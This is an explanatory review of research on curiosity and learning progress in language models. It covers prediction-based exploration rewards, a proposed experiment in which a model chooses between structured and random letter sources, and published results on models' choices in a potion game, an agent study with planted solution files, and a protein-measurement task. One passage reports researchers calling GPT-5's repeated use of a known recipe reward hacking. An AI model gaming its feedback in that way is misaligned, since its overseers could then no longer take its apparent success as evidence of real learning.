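where *μᵢ* is the share of letters that are *i*, *aᵢⱼ* is the probability that *j* follows *i*, and the sum covers all pairs of letters. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) points out that this depends only on the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In the ring, every letter has two equally likely successors, so the entropy rate is 1 bit. If the program moved one place forward nine times out of ten, it would be 0.47 bits. An experimenter who wrote the program can therefore work out how much of the learnable part a model has picked up. A model that levels off at 1.2 bits on the ring strings has removed 0.8 of the 1 bit that it could remove.

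The area between the curve and its final level measures total progress. Finzi and colleagues use this area as a rough estimate of how much structure a network learns during training, and the same calculation works for a prompt. For the learner that counts which letters follow which, the area is about 43 bits after it has seen 100 successors of each of the four letters. The area is zero for a flat curve and small for a pattern simple enough to learn almost at once.

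In practice, even the curve for random strings will fall at first. If a model initially assigns equal probability to all 26 letters, the first letter carries 4.7 bits of surprise, and the curve drops to 2 bits as the model learns that only four letters occur. The curve for ring strings drops in the same way but then continues below 2 bits. The gap between the two curves is therefore better evidence of learning the rule than the fall in either one.

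### From predictions to a reward

A falling curve shows that a learner has made progress, but not which observations it should seek out. To calculate a reward for each observation, earlier curiosity systems had to retrain their predictor repeatedly, which is slow. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether an in-context learner could provide the reward without retraining.

They treat the model as an approximate Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor considers every rule *θ* that could be producing the observations, and averages the predictions of all these rules according to how probable each one is given the history *h*:

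*p*(*y* | *h*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *θ*) *p*(*θ* | *h*)

A sequence model can learn to make Bayesian predictions without listing the possible rules. If it trains on tosses of millions of coins, with every bias equally common, its loss is lowest when it gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads after seeing one head. Bayes' rule gives the same probability when all biases are equally likely.

The experimenter can read off the model's predictions and edit its context, but has no access to the probabilities of the rules. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore propose a reward that needs only predictions. It measures how much an observation *y* helps the model predict everything that comes later:

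reward = Σ [log₂ *p*(*z* | all before *z*) − log₂ *p*(*z* | all before *z* except *y*)]

where the sum covers every later observation *z*. For a coin that the learner knows to be fair, the reward is zero. For the coin of unknown bias, the first toss has an information gain of 0.28 bits. Its expected reward is only 0.08 bits if one more toss follows, but 0.22 bits if nine follow and 0.27 if 99 do. The reward falls short because knowledge about the coin counts only if there are later tosses to predict.

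### Where the reward goes wrong

The paper's main negative result is about environments where each observation depends on the previous one. In a maze, for example, what an agent sees next depends on where it is now. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no single reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain on average in every such environment.

A light can illustrate the proof. At each step it switches between on and off with a fixed probability. In one world the learner knows that this probability is 25%. In another it is either 5% or 45%, and the learner considers both equally likely. In both worlds a Bayesian predictor gives a 25% chance that the light switches at the first step, so a reward based on this prediction alone has the same average in each. But watching the first step provides no information about the switching probability in the first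 world and 0.17 bits in the second.

Two-step predictions would distinguish these worlds, because two switches in a row have a probability of about 6% in the first and 10% in the second. But the proof shows that for any fixed prediction length, however long, there are two worlds with identical predictions and different information gain.

Using ever more later observations doesn't solve this either. Seeing whether the light is on helps predict its next state, even for someone who knows exactly how often it switches. In the world with the known 25%, the proposed reward therefore averages about 0.14 bits per observation for as long as the light keeps switching, although there is nothing to learn. This is a weaker form of the noisy-TV problem. The error would disappear if the model skipped the near future and predicted an ever longer stretch of the distant future, but it would then have to allow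 for everything that might happen in between, which sequence models do poorly.

The positive result covers environments where an outcome depends on the chosen action and the hidden rule but not on earlier events, such as choosing which of several coins to toss. In these environments, the average reward approaches the information gain as the number of later observations grows. The ordinary formula for learning progress can also be used, because the experimenter can ask the model to predict the same result for the same action again. On average, the first reward is below the information gain and the ordinary one is above it. For the first of ten tosses of the coin of unknown bias, they average 0.22 and 0.42 bits, and the information gain is 0.28 bits.

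A reader choosing between two programs that print strings is in this favourable position if each new string is independent of the earlier ones and of the reader's choices. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out measuring progress in a simple choice between structured and random material. It matters more for an agent that browses the web or edits files, because each action changes what the agent sees next.

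### What the experiments showed

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three environments of the favourable kind. In each, they first trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the results of random actions. They then froze it and trained a second network, the policy, to choose actions that earned a reward calculated from the transformer's predictions.

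In the first environment, the policy chose where to measure the height of an invisible landscape divided into squares like a chessboard. Measurements were almost exact on half of the squares, while on the others the variance of the noise was five times that of the landscape. Policies that received either reward for improvement learned the landscape as well as a policy trained directly for accuracy. A policy rewarded for surprise did worse than one that measured at random, and its measurements became less informative as it trained.

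The noisy squares were in the same places in every round, so the policy could learn during training which ones to avoid. The other two environments ruled this out. One was the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the player had eight guesses to find a secret row of seven pegs in six colours. In the noisy version, the game replaced each peg of one particular colour in a guess with a peg of a random colour before giving feedback. That particular colour varied from game to game, and neither network was told which it was.

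The remaining environment, Alchemy, required the policy to work out how potions transform stones. In the noisy version, one kind of stone gave random results. In both games, the policy rewarded for surprise did about as well as the others when there was no noise, but worse than random choice when there was. The rewards for improvement worked in both versions.

These results show that in-context predictions contain a signal that can guide exploration, but not that ordinary language models follow it. The researchers trained the exploring policy to follow the signal, and the transformer, the part that resembles a language model, never chose anything. They also trained the transformer only on the kind of environment in which they tested it.

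A general language model might provide a worse signal. Elmoznino and colleagues note that such models' probabilities often differ from those of a Bayesian predictor, and that in-context improvement levels off as the context grows. A reward for surprise is especially sensitive to bad predictions because it is higher wherever the model predicts worse than it could. Comparing predictions made with and without an observation is less sensitive, since errors that affect both equally cancel out.

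### Is it really learning?

One reason for doubt is that the model may only be recognising something it already knows. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a huge collection of text. On this view, three examples of a translation only indicate which of its existing abilities the model should use, rather than teaching it to translate.

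This doesn't rule out learning progress. A doctor who diagnoses a patient with a known disease learns something about the patient, though nothing new about medicine. A Bayesian predictor likewise learns by narrowing down rules it already considered possible, and its uncertainty about the text it is reading falls.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that language models can learn truly novel tasks in context, but that they struggle to fully overcome preferences from pretraining and don't weight all the information in the prompt equally. de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning. He adds that drawing conclusions from prior knowledge and a few examples isn't always learning, so experiments have to establish what models learn in context.

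Another objection is that nothing in the model changes. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this by proving that earlier text affects a transformer's output just as a small change in its weights would. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by 3, and the earlier text changes that input from 2 to 4, so the output rises from 6 to 12. Raising the weight from 3 to 6 would have produced the same output without the earlier text.

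However, the computer never calculates the changed weights. The equivalence holds for any prompt, including a page of noise, and even for an untrained network, so it doesn't show by itself that the model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues find a closer link to learning in a simplified network with specially chosen weights, where the change is identical to one step of ordinary training on the examples in the prompt.

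In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, treat in-context learning as a boundary case of curiosity. They accept that what a model has just observed can improve its predictions. They suggest testing this by comparing whether its errors on new material fall further than those of a control that didn't receive the observations. But they stress that the function from context to prediction stays the same and only its input changes. They also argue that the improvement doesn't by itself direct the model's actions, and that it is lost when the observations drop out of the context.

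The objection about the fixed function would also apply to the learner that counts letters, yet that learner's predictions clearly improve with experience, even though its formula never changes and only the counts do. The other two objections concern what happens to the improvement afterwards. Its short duration matters for an agent meant to build up knowledge over months, but much less for a choice within one conversation. Whether the improvement directs action can differ between models, and one way to find out is to let a model choose between structured and random material.

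### Learnable for whom?

A model's progress on a text also depends on what the model can compute. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. An eight-entry table determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps.

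With the table known as rule 15, the models' loss quickly reached its minimum. With rule 54 it kept falling slowly, and with rule 30 it didn't fall at all. All three tables are equally short and none involves chance, but rule 30's output was effectively random to these models. In another experiment with only eight steps, a model did learn to predict rule 30's later row from the earlier one, but it never reached the best possible performance at predicting the earlier row from the later one.

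Encrypted text is a more familiar example. If every letter of an English message moves three places along the alphabet, a patient reader can recover the rule. If the cipher is strong, a reader without the key will have a loss curve as flat as for noise, just as with a good pseudorandom generator. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also makes its own version of epiplexity depend on the agent. It measures how much an agent's internal state reveals about the hidden structure of its environment, and an agent with more resources or better starting assumptions can capture more of that structure.

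The automaton results come from training, which updated the weights over as many as 100 million tokens. A model reading a prompt has far less text and can't change its weights, so it may fail to learn a rule that the same network could learn in training.

Random material can also become learnable. A random string of twenty letters from K, M, R and T carries 40 bits of surprise on first reading, but if the prompt then repeats it, a model can copy it from the context with almost no errors. Random material stays unlearnable only if it is new each time.

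Structured material may already be familiar to a language model. The digits of π appear on so many web pages that a model may have memorized the first few hundred. The same could be true of Morse code, simple ciphers and well-known number sequences. If the model already knows this material, it has nothing left to learn from it, even though a person might find it exotic.

The table shows how the same four letters could look to a capable reader that knows from the start that no others occur:

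| Material | Bits per letter at first | Bits per letter later |
|---|---|---|
| New strings from the ring | 2 | about 1 |
| New strings from the ring, rule already known | about 1 | about 1 |
| New random strings | 2 | 2 |
| One random string, repeated | 2 | close to 0 |
| Output of a strong cipher, key unknown | 2 | 2 |

A flat curve can therefore mean that the reader has already mastered the material, that the material is random, or that its rule is too hard. Comparing the curve with the entropy rate helps to separate these cases. If the curve is flat at the entropy rate, the reader has nothing left to learn, but if it is flat well above that rate, the reader is missing a rule. A model that ignores material whose rule it can't learn doesn't necessarily lack curiosity, because the material is noise to that model.

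## How could the choice be put to a language model?

An experimenter could let a language model choose repeatedly between sources of letters and record how its choices change as it learns. The experiment below is an illustration, not a published study, so the choices it describes are predictions. Many of its parts come from experiments with people, and some from experiments with language models.

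### Three sources of letters

All three sources produce strings of 21 letters, using only K, M, R and T. The model makes 40 choices, each time naming a source and receiving a new string from it. All the earlier text stays in its context. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* uses this format for a text version of the potion game, adding each choice and its result to the next prompt.

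The structured source arranges the letters in a hidden cycle, such as K, R, M, T and back to K. It picks the first letter of each string at random. After that, the next letter in the cycle has a probability of 0.85, and each of the other three letters has a probability of 0.05. A string might begin K R M T K R T K R M, where the second T breaks the cycle. Someone who knows the cycle has an average surprise per letter of

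−0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 bits

The random source picks each of the four letters with equal probability, which gives 2 bits per letter. Counting single letters doesn't distinguish the two sources. In the structured source, each letter follows one letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other three with probability 0.05, so its share of the strings is also (0.85 + 3 × 0.05) / 4, or 25%.

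The mastered source works like the structured one but has a different cycle, which the model learns from 20 of the source's strings that the program shows it before the choices begin. The experimenter could instead use an order that the model learned in training, such as A, B, C, D, but then the mastered and structured sources would use different letters.

For a learner that counts which letters follow which, as in the earlier examples, the surprise per letter would develop like this if the counts came out even:

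| Strings chosen from the source | Structured (bits) | Random (bits) | Mastered (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 0.85 |

The learner makes most of its progress on the first string. Shorter strings would spread the learning over more choices, but some would be repeats. With nine letters, 27% of structured strings would follow the cycle without a break, and only four such strings exist, one for each first letter. With 21 letters, 4% would follow the cycle without a break.

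Before the first choice, and again after the 10th, 20th and 30th, the program automatically shows the model one string from each source. Otherwise the model would make its first choices without having seen any strings, and it could keep ignoring a source without ever seeing what it contains. For the same reason, Ten and colleagues made people play 15 rounds with each family of monsters before letting them choose freely.

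### What each drive predicts

In half of the sessions, the structured source switches to a new cycle after the 20th choice, without any announcement. The drives then lead to different sequences of choices:

| Drive | Choices 1–5 | Choices 16–20 | Choices 21–25, after the cycle changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking novelty | Structured and random equally | Structured and random equally | Structured and random equally |
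| Seeking surprise | Random | Random | Structured, then random again |
| Avoiding entropy | Mastered | Mastered and structured about equally | Mastered |
| Preferring the familiar | Mastered | Mastered | Mastered |
| Learning progress | Structured | No preference | Structured |
| None (random choice) | No preference | No preference | No preference |

A model that seeks novelty by choosing the source it has seen least avoids the mastered source, because it has already read 20 strings from it. It divides its choices between the other two and doesn't react when the cycle changes. If it counted pairs of letters instead of strings, it would lean towards the random source, which produces all 16 possible pairs equally often. Its choices would then be hard to distinguish from those of a model that seeks surprise.

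The prediction for surprise follows from the equation Elmoznino and colleagues proved for expected surprise. Once the model has learned the cycles, its expected surprise is just the irreducible entropy, which is 2 bits for the random source and 0.85 bits for the others.

A model that avoids entropy starts by choosing the mastered source because it can't yet predict the structured one. By the 16th choice, it has seen at least two structured strings, because the program showed them without being asked. Its surprise at the two sources is then almost the same (0.96 and 0.85 bits), so it has little reason to prefer either.

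An experimenter needs the mastered source to tell a preference for orderly text from a preference for learning progress. Given only the structured and random sources, a model with either preference would choose the structured one. The mastered source is just as orderly but contains nothing left to learn. It also helps to rule out a fixed preference for moderate surprise, a possible explanation of infants' looking times. A model with that preference would find the two orderly sources equally attractive once it had learned both.

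### Leaving and returning

No single column of the table identifies learning progress with certainty. Early choices of the structured source could come from a preference for material that is both new and orderly. A model that leaves the source later may simply leave any source after a few strings. A return after the cycle changes could be a response to surprise. If the new cycle is the reverse of the old one, a reader that still relies on the old cycle will assign 95% of the letters a probability of only 0.05. Its average surprise is then 4.12 bits, twice the average for random letters.

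The combination is much harder to explain in another way. A model that seeks surprise would return, but it would not have preferred the structured source to the random one at first. If the model left every source after a while, it would return just as often in the sessions where the cycle stayed the same. A preference for new, orderly material could explain the whole sequence only if "new" meant "not yet learned", which is close to learning progress.

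The new cycle must differ from the one used in the mastered source. Four letters allow six cycles, which form three pairs of a cycle and its reverse. The mastered source can take its cycle from one pair, and the structured source can take both of its cycles from another.

A model that follows its learning progress may not return to the structured source immediately. If it measures progress as earlier error minus present error, the rise in error from 0.85 to 4.12 bits counts as large negative progress and makes the source less attractive. A learner that responds to the size of the change in error, not its direction, as in the formula Ten and colleagues used, would return at once. The unrequested string after the 30th choice gives the first kind of learner another chance to find that it can make progress again.

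Between the 5th and 20th choices, a model driven by learning progress also has little reason to prefer any source, because there isn't much left to learn from any of them. The experimenter could add a second structured source with its own cycle. A model that follows learning progress should then switch from one structured source to the other, which is easier to recognise than a loss of preference.

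### Checking that the model can learn the cycle

The structured source is noise to a model that can't learn its cycle, so the experimenter should measure learning separately. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024) reports a suitable test, which compared a language model's predictions with the true transition probabilities in ten sequences built from four states, each generated from its own random probability table. The model's error fell rapidly as it read more of a sequence. Those sequences didn't follow a cycle with occasional breaks, though, so the experimenter must repeat the test with the strings from the actual experiment.

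Some providers don't let users see the probabilities behind a model's answers. With those models, the experimenter can stop a string partway through and ask for the next letter. A model that knows the cycle should name the right letter about 17 times out of 20, compared with 5 for a model that guesses.

These questions belong in separate conversations. A model that has just answered 20 of them may treat letter prediction as its task and choose the structured source for practice. Those conversations should show the same strings in the same order, because what the model can learn also depends on the rest of its context.

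The check may show that the model learns too fast. The 20 strings from the mastered source show how such cycles work, so a capable model might identify the new cycle from the first string, before making any choice. The experimenter would then need a harder rule, such as one in which the next letter depends on the previous two. The model would have to learn the likely successors of 16 pairs of letters instead of four single letters.

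Amayuelas and colleagues also require that a curious agent prefer the more informative action among those about equally useful for its task, and that this preference disappear when researchers switch off the signal that produces it. An ordinary language model has no obvious signal of this kind, but the experimenter can remove what there is to learn by making all three sources random in some sessions. If the model still favours the source that replaced the structured one, its preference has nothing to do with learning. The macaque experiment included similar sessions, in which the buttons produced only tones.

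### Labels, positions and strings

The sources need names, and a model may prefer one name to another. Calling them "pattern" and "noise" would give the answer away, and even A, B and C are not neutral. *GYROval* (2026) reports a preference for the answer labelled "A" in 43 models, even when the order of the answers was shuffled. Invented names such as *zib*, *dov* and *lun* have fewer associations, but the experimenter should still reassign them in every session. Experimenters do the same with pictures in human studies. In the hedge game, Poli and colleagues varied which coloured character followed which hiding pattern, and in the monster game the easiest family for one person was the hardest for another.

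Models can also favour a place in the list, often the first. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' answers moved towards the beginning of the list as the number of options grew. Reversing the numbering of the options suggested that the order mattered more than the numbers. *GYROval*, however, cites a study in which labels mattered more than positions. Since either can matter, the experimenter should vary labels and positions independently, so that *zib* is sometimes the first name in the list and sometimes the last, whatever source it stands for.

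Three sources can appear in six orders, and the program can use each order equally often. *CCD-Bench* (2025), which asked 17 models to choose among ten answers, used a similar scheme, a Latin square, in which every answer appears equally often in every position. The remaining connection between answers and positions was negligible.

Balancing the order can also hide a bias, because a model that always picks the same position will look neutral after its results are averaged over all orders (*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, 2026). In the letter experiment, a model that always named the first source listed would choose each source a third of the time, as would a model driven by learning progress once it had nothing left to learn. The experimenter should therefore report how often the model chose each position as well as each source.

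The strings should differ only in how predictable they are. If random strings were shorter, a model that preferred short answers might choose them for that reason. The strings should have the same number of tokens, not just the same number of letters, because a common group of letters may be one token and a rare group several. Putting spaces between the letters usually prevents this. Both sources should also produce a new string every time, because a model can learn to copy a string it has seen before. The program should discard the few exact repeats that occur in the structured source.

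### Instructions

The instructions should give the model no task beyond choosing. One version might tell it that *zib*, *dov* and *lun* are boxes containing strings of letters, that it can open one box at a time, and that there will be 40 choices. If the instructions asked it to find the rules, choosing the structured source would only show that it had followed instructions. A goal can also change which source looks attractive. In the monster game, the group told to learn chose the random family much more often than the free group did.

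Rewards cause a similar problem. Ten and colleagues paid everyone the same amount partly so that people wouldn't favour the families where they were most often right. Training may have taught a language model to seek approval or correct answers, so it could be drawn to success even without payment. The program should therefore show strings without praise or scores, and without asking the model to guess the next letter. The monster and hedge games included guessing, which makes learning easier to follow, but a model may treat the guessing as a quiz and try to pass it.

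The prompt shouldn't mention curiosity either, or use words such as "interesting", "explore" or "learn". A language model's training data probably includes writing about curiosity, so the model might choose whatever a curious subject would be expected to choose. Even without these words, a model could recognise the set-up as a psychology experiment. *Language Model Goal Selection* includes one version of the potion game about acrobatic moves and another that replaces the potions with invented words such as "daxes" and "blickets". The letter experiment could also use several cover stories. Invented words from published experiments are a poor choice, because the model may associate them with those experiments.

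The experimenter can measure how much the wording matters by adding sessions that mention curiosity. If the model seeks out the structured source only in those sessions, it can imitate a curious learner but doesn't behave like one by default.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the share of choices that go to each source. It should cover short periods, such as the five choices before and after the cycle changes, because an average over the whole session would mix the learning phase with the phase after it.

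A model reads a string as soon as it arrives, so it has no direct equivalent of time spent looking. The number of times in a row it chooses the same source can be used instead. A model that chose at random would stay with a source for 1.5 choices on average. One that repeated its previous choice 80% of the time would stay for an average of five, whatever the source contained. Long stays are therefore evidence of interest only if their length differs between sources or falls as the model learns.

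Switches show when the model leaves a source and where it goes next, which the experimenter can analyse separately, as in the hedge game. Poli and colleagues also controlled for how long a student had stayed with a character, because someone who switches at random will eventually leave too. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, used a similar game with 102 children, who could also switch characters whenever they liked. The children tended to choose characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Those with a stronger interest in learning progress also learned better. The game needs little explanation, so it is a useful template for an experiment that has to avoid suggesting a goal.

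After the last choice, the experimenter can also ask the model which source it found most interesting. Asking earlier could influence the choices. Poli and colleagues asked students which character they liked most and least, and in the monster game people's reported interest was roughly proportional to the time they had spent on each family. A model's answer is harder to interpret because its earlier choices are still in its context, and it may just name the source it chose most often. To test for this, the experimenter could give a second copy of the model the same strings, with no sign that anyone had chosen them, and ask it the same question.

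After the last letter choice, the experimenter could test what the model learned by asking it to continue a string from each source. If the model had often chosen the structured source but couldn't continue its strings, something other than learning probably attracted it. *Language Model Goal Selection* similarly ended with an unannounced test of every potion, because a player who kept making one known potion would succeed throughout the game without learning the others.

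### Telling the drives apart

To find out which drive best explains a model's choices, the experimenter can fit them with the rule that Ten and colleagues used for the monster game:

probability of choosing source *i* = *e*^(*τUᵢ*) / Σ *e*^(*τUₖ*)

*Uᵢ* is how attractive source *i* is according to a particular drive, and the sum covers all three sources. The number *τ* describes how closely the choices follow these values. If *τ* is zero, each source has a 1/3 probability of being chosen.

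This method has difficulty measuring a preference for novelty or familiarity. If a model keeps choosing one source, that source becomes familiar, and a preference for familiarity will then seem to explain the earlier choices that made it familiar. Ten and colleagues left familiarity out of their main model for this reason. The letter experiment reduces the problem because the mastered source is already familiar from the 20 strings at the start, which the model didn't choose.

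Before testing a real model, the experimenter should simulate learners with known drives and check that the analysis identifies them correctly. Poli and colleagues simulated 60 players with known settings, and the learning rates their method recovered correlated at 0.978 with the true ones. In a simpler comparison, Elmoznino and colleagues generated 1,000 random series of measurements in their chessboard landscape and picked out the top tenth for each reward. The series with the most surprise clustered on the noisy squares, while those that most improved later predictions fell elsewhere. If two drives give high scores to the same series of letter choices, the design needs to change.

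### How many runs

The number of runs depends on how strong the effect is and how often the model repeats itself. Suppose the experimenter compares choices 21–25 in sessions with and without a change of cycle. In the sessions without a change, the model chooses the structured source a third of the time. The table shows roughly how many runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

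| Structured source's share after the change | Runs of each kind if choices are independent | Runs of each kind if the model makes the same choice all five times |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 51 |
| 50% | 27 | 133 |
| 40% | 163 | 816 |

Five identical choices give no more information than one, so a repetitive model needs five times as many runs. Treating every choice as separate evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is.

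*Language Model Goal Selection* ran the potion game 50 times with each model, using ten arrangements of potions and ingredients about five times each. Fifty runs of the letter experiment would give 25 runs of each kind. That would be enough to detect a rise to 60% if successive choices were nearly independent, but not if the model usually repeated its choices.

The runs also have to differ from one another. In the main version of the potion game, all five models ran at a temperature of 1, which lets chance influence their answers. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the variation has to come from new strings, cycles, names and orders.

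Some runs may contain no switches. Poli and colleagues excluded four students who stayed with one character, because their choices provided no information about switching. With a language model, the experimenter should keep such runs in the main analysis and report how many there were. If a model stays with the first source it tries in most runs, the few runs with switches are a poor guide to its usual behavior.

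## What have language models chosen so far?

No published experiment seems to offer a language model a free choice between structured and random unfamiliar material. A search of papers from June 2025 onwards found none, but it did not cover AI companies' reports on their models' preferences. In the most similar experiments, models chose a goal, came across something useful, or decided what to measure next. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose differently.

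### Six potions

The potion game comes closest to offering a free choice. When 175 students played it, they generally favoured potions they had not yet mastered. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* tested five models from 2025 on a text version of the game: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B, and Centaur, which its developers fine-tuned on psychology experiments.

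Each game had 12 practice rounds, two for each potion, before the 144 free rounds and the final test, which gave no feedback.

The researchers measured how widely players spread their choices by

goal entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of the 144 rounds that went to potion *i*. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is not in bits. It is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and 1.79 for one who chooses all six equally often. Making one potion 140 times and another 4 times gives 0.13.

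| Player | Correct in free rounds | Correct on final test | Same potion as in previous round | Goal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept using it. In more than half of its games, it never changed potion during the free rounds. Finding one recipe is easy, because a player who tries two different recipes for each potion during practice has about a 60% chance of finding at least one that works. GPT-5's test score of 22% is what a player would get on average by knowing one two-ingredient recipe and guessing the other five.

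Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but much less successful. In at least half of its games, it didn't make a single potion in 144 rounds. No potion has more than 24 possible recipes, so it must have kept trying recipes that had already failed. In all 50 games, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. The paper reports a bias towards the first option in most models, but its statistics support this only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur. Qwen3 32B preferred later options, and GPT-5 had no clear preference for any position.

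The position bias also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's average misleading. The model chose the easier, two-ingredient potions in 62% of rounds, almost the same as people's 61%. But in most games it chose them either nearly always or hardly ever, depending on which kind of potion came first.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. It also sometimes cycled through the potions, as people did. This fits a preference for learning progress while there were still recipes to find, but a player that always chose the potion it had made least often would spread its choices the same way.

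### What repetition means

A learner guided by its own progress should stop choosing a potion once it knows the recipe, but GPT-5 kept choosing potions it already knew how to make. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning the model exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. However, the prompt described a game about creating potions and asked which one the model would like to create. A player could reasonably conclude that the aim was to make as many potions as possible.

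The main experiment also gave the models little opportunity to think. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, for example. When the researchers asked three of the models to reason step by step, the effects differed:

| Model | Same potion as in previous round | Goal entropy | Correct on final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% → 30% | 1.51 → 1.70 | 99% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 98% | 0.12 → 0.04 | 22% → 32% |
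| Qwen3 32B | 94% → 69% | 0.20 → 0.73 | 19% → 38% |

Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B explore more widely but made GPT-5 even more repetitive. Telling GPT-5 to act like a student in the original study hardly changed its choices. In a version about acrobatic moves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 45% of free rounds instead of 7%, but it still repeated its previous choice 96% of the time.

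The researchers also had GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, play on a copy of the website the students had used. It repeated its previous choice in 84% of rounds, was right in 27%, and scored 18% on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it tended to repeat failed recipes as well as successful ones. This was a small follow-up with a different interface, so it doesn't show that newer models explore less.

Some of the repetition extends beyond potions. In another game from the same paper, players filled fishing nets with one of three kinds of sea animal and lost their progress if they switched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each, even when another animal had become a much better choice. The order of the options varied from round to round, so a preference for the first position can't explain this. GPT-5 also persisted longer than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were about as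 persistent as people, and Centaur gave up too soon.

A model with such habits could stay with a source of letters, structured or random, simply because it had chosen that source first.

The potion game does not show whether even Gemini 2.5 Pro would avoid noise, because every recipe was learnable. Adding a potion that succeeded at random, whatever the ingredients, would help answer this.

Models may also need help to learn over many rounds. *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* describes a test in which models had to work out a hidden causal structure over a series of trials. Recent models struggled to improve from trial to trial until the researchers prompted them to summarise their observations regularly. The summaries also helped some models learn again after the rules changed unexpectedly. A model that doesn't combine its observations in this way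 may make no progress on structured material, and so have no reason to prefer it to noise.

### Solutions that agents ignored

A curious learner should also follow up an unexpected discovery. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this with agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks. They placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. In two sets of tasks, it was in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the third, they wrote in a tool's instructions that one of its commands would return the complete solution.

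Three models from 2025 took part: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and versions of Command A Reasoning that the researchers had fine-tuned. The ranges in this table cover all three:

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (work on a command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
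| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | over 90% | at most 6% |

The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b in AppWorld. The description of the solution command appeared in 97.5% of its runs, but it used the command in only 0.5%. The tasks were not easy for it, since it completed only 40.5% of them when there was no solution to find.

The agents' behaviour depended strongly on their settings. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b followed up 18% of the solutions it came across with low reasoning effort and 46% with high effort. Agents also followed up more often when they had only a basic command line and no file-editing tool. The researchers suggest that agents with an editing tool start using it immediately instead of looking around first. Telling agents to investigate every file they discovered also made them follow up more often, and produced the best results on the original Terminal-Bench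 tasks.

Training also affected how often a model used the solution. A version of Command A Reasoning trained on AppWorld tasks used it in 3.7% of AppWorld runs, compared with 6.3% for a version trained on a wider range of command-line tasks. The first version nevertheless completed more AppWorld tasks in a single attempt.

Opening the file would have taken one command and removed most of the agent's uncertainty about how to do the task, so the low rates suggest that the agents did not consistently choose actions by how much they could learn from them. Amayuelas and colleagues cite the study as evidence that interacting with an environment is not enough for curiosity.

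Some agents may have left the solution alone for another reason, such as regarding a ready-made answer as cheating. They also had an assigned task, so ignoring the file doesn't show what they would have explored without one. The researchers didn't include an unexpected but useless file, such as one containing random characters, so they couldn't check whether agents opened informative files more often than uninformative ones.

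### Measuring the same thing again

An experiment with noisy measurements gives a better indication of how models respond when information is running out. In *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), models searched for the best of 160,000 simulated proteins. Each protein was a string of four letters with a hidden true value. A measurement returned this value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the value. The model had 60 measurements and could use each one on a new protein or on one it had already tested.

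Testing a protein again can be useful because a high reading may be due to luck. But it becomes less useful each time. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the learner initially has no idea of the true value, the information gain from the *n*th reading, for *n* of at least 2, is

information gain = ½ log₂ [*n* / (*n* − 1)]

The second reading provides 0.5 bits about the protein's value, the tenth 0.08 bits and the twentieth 0.04 bits.

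Karim and Keon used one artificial set of values and two sets from real proteins, called GB1 and PhoQ. They renamed the building blocks of the real proteins so that models couldn't answer from memory. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that varied its best protein so far by one letter at a time and tested the best one again a fixed number of times per round. This table gives the share of measurements that went to proteins already tested:

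| Player | Artificial set | GB1 | PhoQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (2026) | 75% | 63% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 94% | 92% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | 91% | 96% | 90% |
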